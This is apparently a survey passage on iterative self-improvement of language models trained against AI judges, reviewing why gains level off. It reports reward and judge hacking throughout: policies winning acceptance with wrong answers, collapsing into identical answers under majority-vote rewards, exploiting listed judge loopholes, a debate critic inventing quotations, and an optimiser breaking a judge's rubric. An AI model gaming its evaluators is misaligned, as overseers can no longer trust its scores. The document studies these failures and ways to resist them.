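The judge's repeated errors do not seem to be the only obstacle. In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave their models the reference answers, an external check that should remove those errors, and the gains still stopped.

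EvoCoT started from models that had already been through ordinary RLVR and collected maths problems that a model had failed on all eight tries. A model normally learns nothing from such problems. EvoCoT gives the model the final answer and has it write the reasoning that leads there, then keeps the reasoning if the model can derive the right answer from it. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, at first with the whole chain of reasoning supplied. Steps are removed one at a time from the end until the model has only the question. In the next round, the improved model writes new reasoning. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks.

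| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

Two of the three models gained more in the second round than in the first, and then all three got worse. The larger second-round gains are not strong evidence of compounding, since about half of the first model's gain came from solving three more problems on a single 40-problem benchmark.

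The method did teach the models to solve problems they had failed before. The smallest model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 68 to 90 percent, while it gained about 3 points on the benchmarks.

Among the problems that stayed unsolved, Liu, Li and colleagues found more than 30 with wrong reference answers, roughly a tenth of the total. On others, the model could not construct the reasoning even when given the answer. It argued for a different answer, or wrote something unrelated and attached the correct answer at the end. They conclude that the loop stops improving the model when the model can no longer explain the answers it is shown, and that the loop cannot supply knowledge missing from pretraining. A better judge would not help with either problem.

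Most of these experiments stop after two to four rounds, partly because of the cost of computing. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended its runs from three rounds to five, using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. With STaR and ReST-EM, two established methods that train a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer, accuracy rose at first and then fell. *Better, Faster* attributes the decline to overfitting on easy problems, which supply most of the accepted solutions. Its own method, HSIR, collects more solutions to hard problems and was still improving accuracy in the fifth round. But the gains kept shrinking, which the paper interprets as a sign of an upper bound.

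The same thing happened in a quite different task. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite formal proofs to make them shorter or better organised. One of its three measures of quality peaked in round 2 and the other two in round 3, after which the scores levelled off or got worse. The paper suggests that by then the model had learned the common and most useful kinds of rewriting, and only narrow or noisy examples were left.

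A much longer run in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) shows that adding rounds does not guarantee improvement. GPT-4o rewrote its own prompt 101 times in a row, with no training of its weights. About 30 percent of the distinct words in the prompt were new each time, but the model's behaviour did not measurably change. The model could not detect this lack of progress because the changed wording made each version look new.

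HSIR kept improving for five rounds when scored against an answer key, and the meta-rewarding model improved for four rounds as graded by GPT-4. Neither showed gains that grew from round to round.

### Why the gains level off

A loop with an external check contains one process that could make gains grow. A better model produces more right answers, so more of its answers pass the check, and the next round has more training data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, turn this into a guarantee. If a model has accuracy $x$ before a round, then with high probability its accuracy afterwards is at least

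$$F(x) = 1 - \gamma - \frac{A}{\sqrt{x}}$$

This leaves out a small correction under the square root. Here $\gamma$ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and $A$ shrinks as the number of questions per round grows. Applying $F$ repeatedly gives a lower bound on accuracy after any number of rounds.

With the invented values $\gamma = 0.05$ and $A = 0.2$, a model that starts at 6 percent has a floor of 13 percent after one round, then 40, 63 and 70 percent, and the floor settles at 71. The guaranteed gains are about 7, 27, 23 and 6 points, so $r$ starts well above 1 and then drops below it. Each improvement adds a lot of training data while the model is weak, but this effect fades as the model gets stronger because most of its answers are already accepted. With these values, the floor never rises above 71 percent, and it falls if the model starts below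 5 percent.

The guaranteed gains can grow from one round to the next only where the slope of $F$ exceeds 1. Combined with the paper's condition for the guarantee to hold, this requires accuracy below about one third, whatever the constants are. So even in the theory most favourable to compounding, gains compound only for models that fail most of the time, and the compounding stops as accuracy rises. The theory also assumes a check that never errs. However, $F$ is a lower bound, so a model may do better than the theory guarantees.

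The experiments support the broad picture. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran three rounds with six models on GSM8K and on the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated problems. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, started at 97.9 percent on the second set and got slightly worse. On GSM8K two small Llama models that started below 7 percent finished lower than they began, while Qwen3-32B rose from 38.6 to 43.8 percent with gains of 2.9, 1.6 and 0.7 points. (These accuracies are far below what such models usually reach on GSM8K, so the changes are more informative than the levels.)

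Three of the models fit the theory less well on DeepMind Mathematics. They improved in the first round, improved more in the second, and then slowed in the third. Qwen3-8B, for example, went up by 1.5, 4.2 and 1.9 points. These models started at 56 to 85 percent, where the guaranteed gains should already be shrinking. The mismatch may be due to chance or to something the theory leaves out.

The amount of data had a larger effect than repetition. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 27.5 to 23.5 percent over three rounds. With 2,400 questions per round, it rose to 30.7 percent, and to 32.9 percent when the model could also try each question up to 16 times. Moving from easy to hard questions over the rounds also improved results on many kinds of problem, by as much as 17 points on one kind of arithmetic, but worsened them on a few.

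Without an external check, the theory needs a definition of what the judge rewards. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simple judge that scores each of the model's answers by the probability the model assigns to it, as Huang and colleagues did in their theory of sharpening. They show that one round can fail badly if the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. Over repeated rounds, the influence of a poor start shrinks exponentially, leaving an error that depends mainly on the number of samples per round.

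This guarantees that the final model will put most of its probability on its own favourite answer, but not that the answer is right. In the earlier example with two-token answers, one round raised every probability to the power 5 and took the favourite from 0.36 to 0.55. A second round does the same to the new probabilities and takes the favourite to 0.98. Each round multiplies the log-odds of the favourite against each rival by five, so confidence compounds here, with an $r$ of 5. It grows just as quickly when the favourite is wrong.

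The theorem also gives less credit to repetition than its title suggests. Its error bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ the number of samples in each. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the starting model's probability for its favourite answer, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its favourite on any prompt in any round, including the start. From these definitions it follows that $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The second term, the only one that shrinks with more rounds, is therefore never larger than the first, even when $T$ is 1. Any number of further rounds can at best halve the bound. Actual errors may fall by more than that, but the theorem does not show it. Fu and colleagues also assume that $c$ stays above zero throughout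 and that the model can represent the ideal update exactly.

The third account follows the policy and the judge separately. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, measure two uncertainties (lower is better): $U_s$ for the model's ordinary answers and $U_v$ for the answers it selects as its best. They assume that the difference between the two, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives both down. In the simplest version,

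$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha k G, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta k G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G(t) = G_0\, e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the ordinary and the selected answers improve, and $k$ is a positive constant. If one round takes one unit of time, each gain is $e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)}$ times the one before, and this factor is our $r$. With $k(\alpha - \beta) = 0.7$, $r$ is about 0.5.

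Whether self-improvement saturates or compounds in this model depends on which of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is larger. Sun and colleagues assume that ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones, and saturation follows from that assumption. If the selected answers improved faster, the gap would widen with every round, the same equations would give an $r$ above 1, and self-improvement would compound. The model therefore does not prove that self-improvement must saturate.

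Their own measurements agree with the assumption. In training runs on several models, the uncertainties followed the predicted exponential curves, and the selected answers stayed ahead. But uncertainty measures ability only indirectly, since a confidently wrong model also has low uncertainty. Song and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence because it measured the gap in accuracy, which closed at every model size they tried.

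## When the model learns to satisfy the judge instead of the task

Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, so a wrong answer that gets past the judge counts for as much as a right one. If the policy learns to reproduce the accepted answers and drops the rest, each kind of answer grows or shrinks according to how often the judge accepts it:

$$p_i' = \frac{a_i\,p_i}{\sum_j a_j\,p_j}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_i'$ are the shares of answers of kind $i$ before and after the round, and $a_i$ is the rate at which the judge accepts that kind. Over many rounds, the kind with the highest acceptance rate displaces all the others, even if it was rare at the start.

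The earlier example of a judge that never notices a certain flaw in answers showed how the decline begins. In this example, only one answer in a hundred has the flaw, and there are more rounds. The judge still accepts 80 percent of right answers, and it accepts 30 percent of wrong answers without the flaw.

| After round | Answers that are right | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 51% |
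| 5 | 92% | 81% |
| 10 | 81% | 84% |
| 20 | 32% | 94% |
| 30 | 5% | 99% |

A developer without an answer key sees only the last column and would think the model was still improving in round 30, when 95 percent of its answers are wrong. This is judge hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive, since the update reinforces whatever scores well.

The weak point can also lie in the software around the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions, without changing any weights, to bring its ratings of code closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained ratings, and the evaluation software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference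 ratings than the judge had been, and the loop adopted the broken instructions. This is one practitioner's account of small test suites, but it shows that optimising for a score can exploit an unnoticed error in the evaluation software.

### The overoptimisation curve

OpenAI researchers measured this rise and fall several years ago. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score, which represents true quality, followed the curve

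$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $d$ measures how far training has moved away from it. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the feedback helps, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its errors eat into that benefit. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the score is $\beta d$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5, and is back to zero when $d$ reaches about 12. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak out to about 10 and raises it to 3.1.

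Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. Policy size made little difference, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. If that holds more widely, a loop that improves only the policy will not get more useful training out of the same judge, which is one reason to keep training the judge as well. The penalty for drift acted like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given distance.

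These were trained reward models that output a number, not language models prompted for a verdict, and the "true" score also came from a model. But the curve also appears in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stretch where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. A judge can also fail earlier, by accepting a larger share of outputs without ever producing a measurable gain.

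### More acceptance without more accuracy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The judges' weights stayed fixed throughout training, and they received the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The reward came from the probability they gave to "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang tested 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four runs each.

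The table shows the seven pairs with the smaller policy, which solved 33 percent of the held-out problems before training. AUC is the probability that the judge initially scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge (parameters in billions) | AUC | Held-out accuracy after 150 steps | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong training answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
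|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.740 | 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.844 | 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.885 | 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.762 | 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.842 | 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2 (1) | 0.759 | 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 0.829 | 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |

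The larger policy started at 61 percent and finished between 43 and 61 percent. No pair gained more than 4 points at any evaluation when averaged over runs. The sampling error with 200 test problems is about 3.5 points, so these results don't rule out small gains.

Wang then repeated the training with true labels as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges caused this policy's earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is consistent with no gain. Its flat accuracy may therefore be due to the short training recipe as much as to the judge, although the recipe does not explain why weak judges lowered accuracy to 9 or 2 percent.

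Accuracy during training looked more encouraging. The share of correct answers among the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose by 23 points after 50 steps when answers were sampled randomly, but by only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, which is within the margin of error. Most of the apparent progress was therefore sharpening.

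The wrong answers that the judges accepted mostly contained ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. An AI agent classified 220 accepted answers that had been marked wrong and found a faulty plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. For all but one judge, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a rule against long answers would not have caught them.

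Better judges limited hacking. Within each family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, and across all 12 pairs, a higher AUC was associated with less hacking (rank correlation −0.69). Size alone did not predict hacking well, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47 and 89 percent of the small policy's wrong answers.

How quickly hacking sets in is less clear. One hypothesis is that it sets in later when the judge's skill exceeds the policy's by more. Wang compared two pairs, and hacking set in about 3.5 times sooner in the pair where the judge had the larger advantage. That counts against the hypothesis, but 12 pairs that share policies and judges cannot separate the effect of the judge's own quality from the effect of its advantage. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it also came from a different model family.

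The study's finding of almost no gain is poor evidence about frontier models, because its policies were weak, its judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and it had no penalty for drift. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used a much stronger policy, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and a judge that reasons before voting. The policy's accuracy on hard maths problems rose from just below 67 percent to a peak of 72.6 percent before reward hacking brought it down. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 67 percent of the problems itself, so it had trained the policy to a higher accuracy than its own.

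### Errors that judge and policy share

A judge's average accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy's answers away from that set. The judge with overall acceptance rates of 80 and 30 percent might accept answers in a particular style more often, perhaps because its own answers have that style.

| | Preferred style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 65% |
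| Wrong answers accepted | 45% | 15% |

If the policy begins with an even mix of styles, the first round of filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, as before. But the judge also rewards the style, so the policy drifts towards it. Once nearly all answers use that style, the multiplier falls to 95/45, or about 2.1. The feedback becomes less useful, even though the judge is unchanged, because training has moved the policy to the style where the judge is most lenient. Something like this happened in Wang's experiment, where policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge began to present their final answers in a format common in Llama's own writing.

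Using the same model as policy and judge makes shared errors more likely, since a mistake that seems plausible to the model when it answers will tend to seem plausible when it judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts while making it answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

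If $A$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy is

$$(1-A)f - Am \;\le\; 1-A$$

When the model is 20 percent accurate, the judge can overstate its performance by up to 80 points. When Zhou let the same model reason, it started at 84 percent, so the judge could overstate its performance by at most 16 points, and the measured overstatement was 9. Judge hacking can therefore inflate scores most on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are the problems that further rounds of improvement depend on.

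A panel of judges, like repeated verdicts from one judge, helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. Zhou had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families mark the trained policy's wrong answers, and the three unanimously accepted 55 percent of them. Their individual acceptance rates were 91, 57 and 92 percent, so even independent errors would have let 47 percent through. The panel failed mainly because these individual rates had risen so high, even for the two judges that took no part in the training. The dependence between judges was clearer before training, when the panel accepted 44 percent of wrong answers, compared with the 24 percent expected from independent errors.

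Wang found less overlap. Almost none of the mistakes that fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge also fooled a Llama judge, and only some of those that fooled the larger Qwen judges did. A judge from another family may therefore help, but its errors have to be checked against the policy's own answers.

Zhou's more effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72 percent to about 1 percent, and stayed at zero when these verdicts supplied the reward. However, the judge could solve about 93 percent of the problems that the policy got wrong, because the policy had to answer without reasoning. The remedy requires the judge to solve each problem instead of just checking the answer, so it gives up the advantage that made AI feedback attractive, which is that a judge can be useful on problems it cannot solve.

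### Agreement as a reward

A model can also train without a judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each maths problem and rewarded those that matched the most common final answer. This works if right answers tend to agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. For example, if 12 of the 32 answers are 7 and no other answer appears more than 5 times, training will favour 7, which is more likely to be correct than any other answer.

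Early in training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its average score on three held-out competition tests. On two of the three training sets, its best score matched that of a model trained on true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it at first improved as fast as it did with true answers, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training with true answers kept improving the model beyond that point.

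As accuracy fell, agreement jumped to nearly its maximum. The model had begun to write meaningless text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This strategy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree. The same collapse occurred on an easier training set after more than two passes through the data, so even there the method had only delayed it.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies.

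- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. One percent of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point, but this brings back an external check.
- They took the majority answers from the starting model once and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached a similar level.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and came close to the result of training with true answers on the full set. Choosing problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed worked too, and needs no labels.

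With the second remedy, majority votes from the improving policy taught it no more than votes frozen at the start, and they made training less stable. This counts against compounding, because the updated votes should have taught the policy more if a better model gave better feedback. The third remedy works by avoiding the problems on which the model's answers disagree most, which limits how far it can take a model beyond what it already does fairly well.

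### Finding the weak point before training

Knowing which wrong answers a judge accepts is not enough to predict what a policy will learn, because the policy must also produce them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times (\text{rate at which the policy produces a flaw}) \times (\text{rate at which the judge accepts it})$$

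where $N$ is the number of answers per training step. With 256 answers, a flaw that appears in 4 percent of them and passes half the time earns about 5 rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 1 percent and passes 90 percent of the time earns about 2. An audit of the judge alone would flag the second as more dangerous, but the policy gets more practice at the first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges that compared each answer with a reference. They looked at 14 known kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics but are accepted by some judges. The policy exploited such a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the flaws by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first one exploited in 6 of those 12 runs, and ranking them by the policy's production rate alone did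 so in 2.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, was 97.9 percent accurate but was exploited in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3 percent accurate but was exploited in only one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Because the update compares each reward with the average for the same problem, a wrong answer that the judge accepts gains more when most other answers fail. Here, such answers received about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. Together with Zhou's limit and the collapse on DAPO, this suggests that a loop becomes easier to corrupt as it moves to problems at the edge of the policy's ability.

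The audit has a narrow range. The policy almost never produced these flaws on its own, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data, and runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The audit also covers only flaws that someone has already listed, whereas the mistakes in Wang's study were ordinary wrong solutions. Fixing one flaw was not enough to stop exploitation either. In two runs where the researchers blocked the flaw that had been exploited first, the policy began exploiting another one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the original.

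### Debate

Kenton and colleagues tried to help the judge during training instead. One copy of the policy writes a solution, a second copy with the same weights criticises it, and the weaker frozen judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one can gain only if the other loses.

Without a critic, the policy learned to add fake commentary from the judge, which appeared in about 90 percent of its answers by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

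| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered 45 percent of the difference between the judge and true answers. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Stability would also help if reward hacking can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, as research cited by Kenton and colleagues indicates.

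The critic can hack the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, so the researchers capped its replies at 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Another team, working with easier problems and smaller models, found that critics exploited the judge more as training went on. All this evidence comes from maths, where researchers can check who was right. Debate may work less well where persuasive arguments are harder to tell from sound ones.

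Debate is nevertheless one of the few arrangements here in which the feedback could improve along with the policy, since both come from the same model. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, however, the critic's progress faded after roughly a quarter of the training and the solver's after about 40 percent, still short of the level reached with true answers. The critic seems to have been capable of more, because it learned to classify solutions accurately when trained directly on true labels. It improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the truth.

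## Training the judge along with the model

Debate helps a fixed judge, but a developer can also train the judge. Compounding seems to require this, because the judge has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones every round. The policy's remaining mistakes also get harder to spot, so the judge has to improve faster than its task gets harder.

Getting better at answering does not reliably make a model better at judging. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with known answers. They rewarded one version of each model for solving the problems and another only for judging its own solutions correctly. The table shows how often each version correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

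| Parameters (billions) | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on answering had almost no effect on the smallest model's judging and made the middle model a worse judge. It improved the largest model's judging nearly as much as training on judging did, so the problem may shrink with size, though one model is weak evidence. The Self-Rewarding models also became slightly better judges without further judging examples.

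Researchers have therefore trained judges deliberately. Some train a judge on problems with known answers and then use it to help the policy, some train one model to be both judge and policy, and some alternate between training the judge and the policy.

### Learning to judge from reference solutions

A judge trained with an answer key can learn that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. Finding the error is easier for a model that can compare the solution with a full reference solution.

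In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a small model write critiques while seeing the reference solution, and kept those that reached the right verdict. They trained their judge to imitate these critiques without seeing the reference, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They had to balance right and wrong solutions in the training data because the judge otherwise learned to reject everything. With 16 answers per maths problem, weighting each answer's vote by the judge's approval raised accuracy over a plain majority vote from 55.7 to 58.2 percent for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 61.8 to 63.0 percent for one with 7 billion. The judge was not used to train the policy, so the gain depends on keeping the judge to weight the votes.

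Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, also trained the policy. Their policy and judge both start from Qwen3-8B.

1. The policy attempts maths problems that come with reference solutions.
2. The judge reads a problem and an attempt, and writes a verdict with comments. The same model, with a prompt that includes the reference solution, acts as the teacher. Training moves the judge's output probabilities towards the teacher's.
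3. The judge also earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the answer key.
4. The researchers freeze the judge. The policy now answers a problem, reads the judge's comments and revises, for several turns. Its reward depends only on whether its final answer matches the key.
5. In the test that matters most here, the policy answers new problems on its own.

The judge's comments serve as advice, never as the reward, so the policy isn't rewarded for fooling the judge. A judge trained in step 2 to imitate the teacher's finished comments brought no improvement. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the judge never having continued from its own words during training.

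The test set had about 300 problems. The original Qwen3-8B succeeded on fewer than 20 percent of its tries in the "Hard" half and failed all 32 tries on each problem in the "Hardest" half. Before step 4, the policy had trained on answer keys until it stopped improving. Training with the judge then raised the accuracy of its first, unaided answer from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on Hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on the Hardest. Continuing the answer-key training for the same number of steps brought no gain.

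Most of this improvement came from practice at revising rather than from a better judge. On the two sets together, the first answer was right 23.7 percent of the time before step 4. This rose to 29.8 percent when the policy practised revising in response to its own comments, with no specially trained judge, and to 31.2 percent with the trained judge. Practice therefore accounts for 6.1 of the 7.5 points, and the remaining 1.4 could be chance on a test of this size. This counts against compounding, because the next round would start from the unaided policy, which a better judge barely improved.

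The trained judge helped more when it was available during the test. After 20 revisions, accuracy was 43.3 percent with the trained judge and 39.4 percent with the policy commenting on its own work. Training also improved the judge's comments. When the researchers replaced the judge's verdicts with true ones, an untrained judge's comments still added 5.2 points on Hard problems, and the trained judge's added a further 3.2. When Wu and Raghunathan say that gains "compound" over such revisions, they mean that repeated revision keeps improving an answer while the weights stay fixed.

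They ran only one iteration of training with the judge in the loop. They expect a stronger policy to produce harder mistakes for the next judge to learn from, but they did not train that judge. They found that the recipe still produced a useful judge when it started from the stronger policy that had finished its ordinary training.

### One model in both roles

Training a model to judge can also improve its answers directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model solved problems, and the team used an answer key to assemble equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They then rewarded the model only for judging these solutions correctly. It still became about as accurate at solving problems as a model trained only to answer. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks.

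| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Matching the answer-trained model required only a fairly small improvement, at least for the smallest model. With a majority vote over 32 answers, the smallest model scored 52.2 percent on the MATH500 benchmark before any training, 54.2 percent after training to answer and 55.2 percent after training to judge.

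The models' reasoning changed more. The largest judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as its answer-trained counterpart. Chen and colleagues suggest that it detects errors as it makes them and does less unnecessary checking. To test this, they planted errors in partly finished solutions, and the judge-trained model recovered from them more often.

Judging practice can thus improve the policy, which gives a developer a second reason to train the judge. But the rewards for the model's answers and the labels for every judging example came from the answer key, never from the model's own verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better judge would have produced better feedback. The advantage of alternating over answering alone was also modest, at 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points.

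### Critics for writing and open-ended questions

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for tasks that have no answer key, such as essays. A critic is a judge that writes comments, and this one was trained on how useful its comments were to a particular policy. Both the critic and the policy started as Qwen3-8B.

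The policy wrote a draft, the critic commented on it, and the policy revised the draft. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then scored the whole exchange on whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. This score was the critic's reward. The policy then trained by DPO to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts. In the version that Kim and colleagues call co-evolution, the critic and the policy alternated, training three times each.

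| Critic used to train the policy | Writing | Open-ended questions | Key points covered in research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.3 | 34.9 | 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B without further training | 75.4 | 36.0 | 73.5% |
| 8-billion critic, trained once | 76.0 | 36.5 | 75.2% |
| 8-billion critic, retrained every round | 76.7 | 39.8 | 76.1% |

Separate models graded these results: WritingBench's own evaluator for writing, GPT-4o-mini for the open-ended questions and GPT-4.1-mini for the reports. The scores on open-ended questions varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so they are weak evidence. Three students also compared answers to 50 writing prompts without knowing which model wrote which. On 36 prompts they preferred the policy with the retrained critic, and on 5 they preferred the policy whose critic was trained only once.

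Most of the gain came before any retraining. On writing, a critic trained once brought 3.6 points, and retraining it added 0.8. Some of that 0.8 might come from fresh drafts rather than from retraining the critic, because the policy in the three-round version learned from new drafts after every update, while the single-stage version took all its training pairs from the starting policy.

Another experiment gives a better reason to keep updating the critic. Kim and colleagues trained critics for three different policies and used each to train the 8-billion-parameter policy. The critic made for that policy raised its writing score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 for a critic made for a Qwen model half the size and 2.3 for one made for a smaller Llama model. A critic fitted to last round's weaker policy may likewise be less useful for training the current one. If so, retraining the critic would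 keep gains from shrinking but would not by itself make them grow.

Their preliminary test with untrained models is more favourable to compounding, because larger policies improved more than smaller ones when given the same comments. If a policy also gets better at using comments as it trains, each round of feedback could help it more than the last. But the test compared models of different sizes, and larger policies might simply be better at revising.

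The critic's reward always came from the same frozen model, gpt-oss-120B, so further training of the critic does not remove errors that this model makes consistently. Excluding ties, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 78 percent of comparisons between exchanges. This suggests that the ranking is not peculiar to one model, but the two models could still share errors. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains critics and policies for agents that act in simulated environments, and it acknowledges the same weakness. Its critics and policies both learn from one external reward model and can inherit its errors.

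Other systems train the criteria too. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains a policy together with a model that writes rubrics, and Rubric ARM, which alternates between training the rubric writer and training the judge that applies the rubrics. Training more components makes it harder to tell whether a new judge is better.

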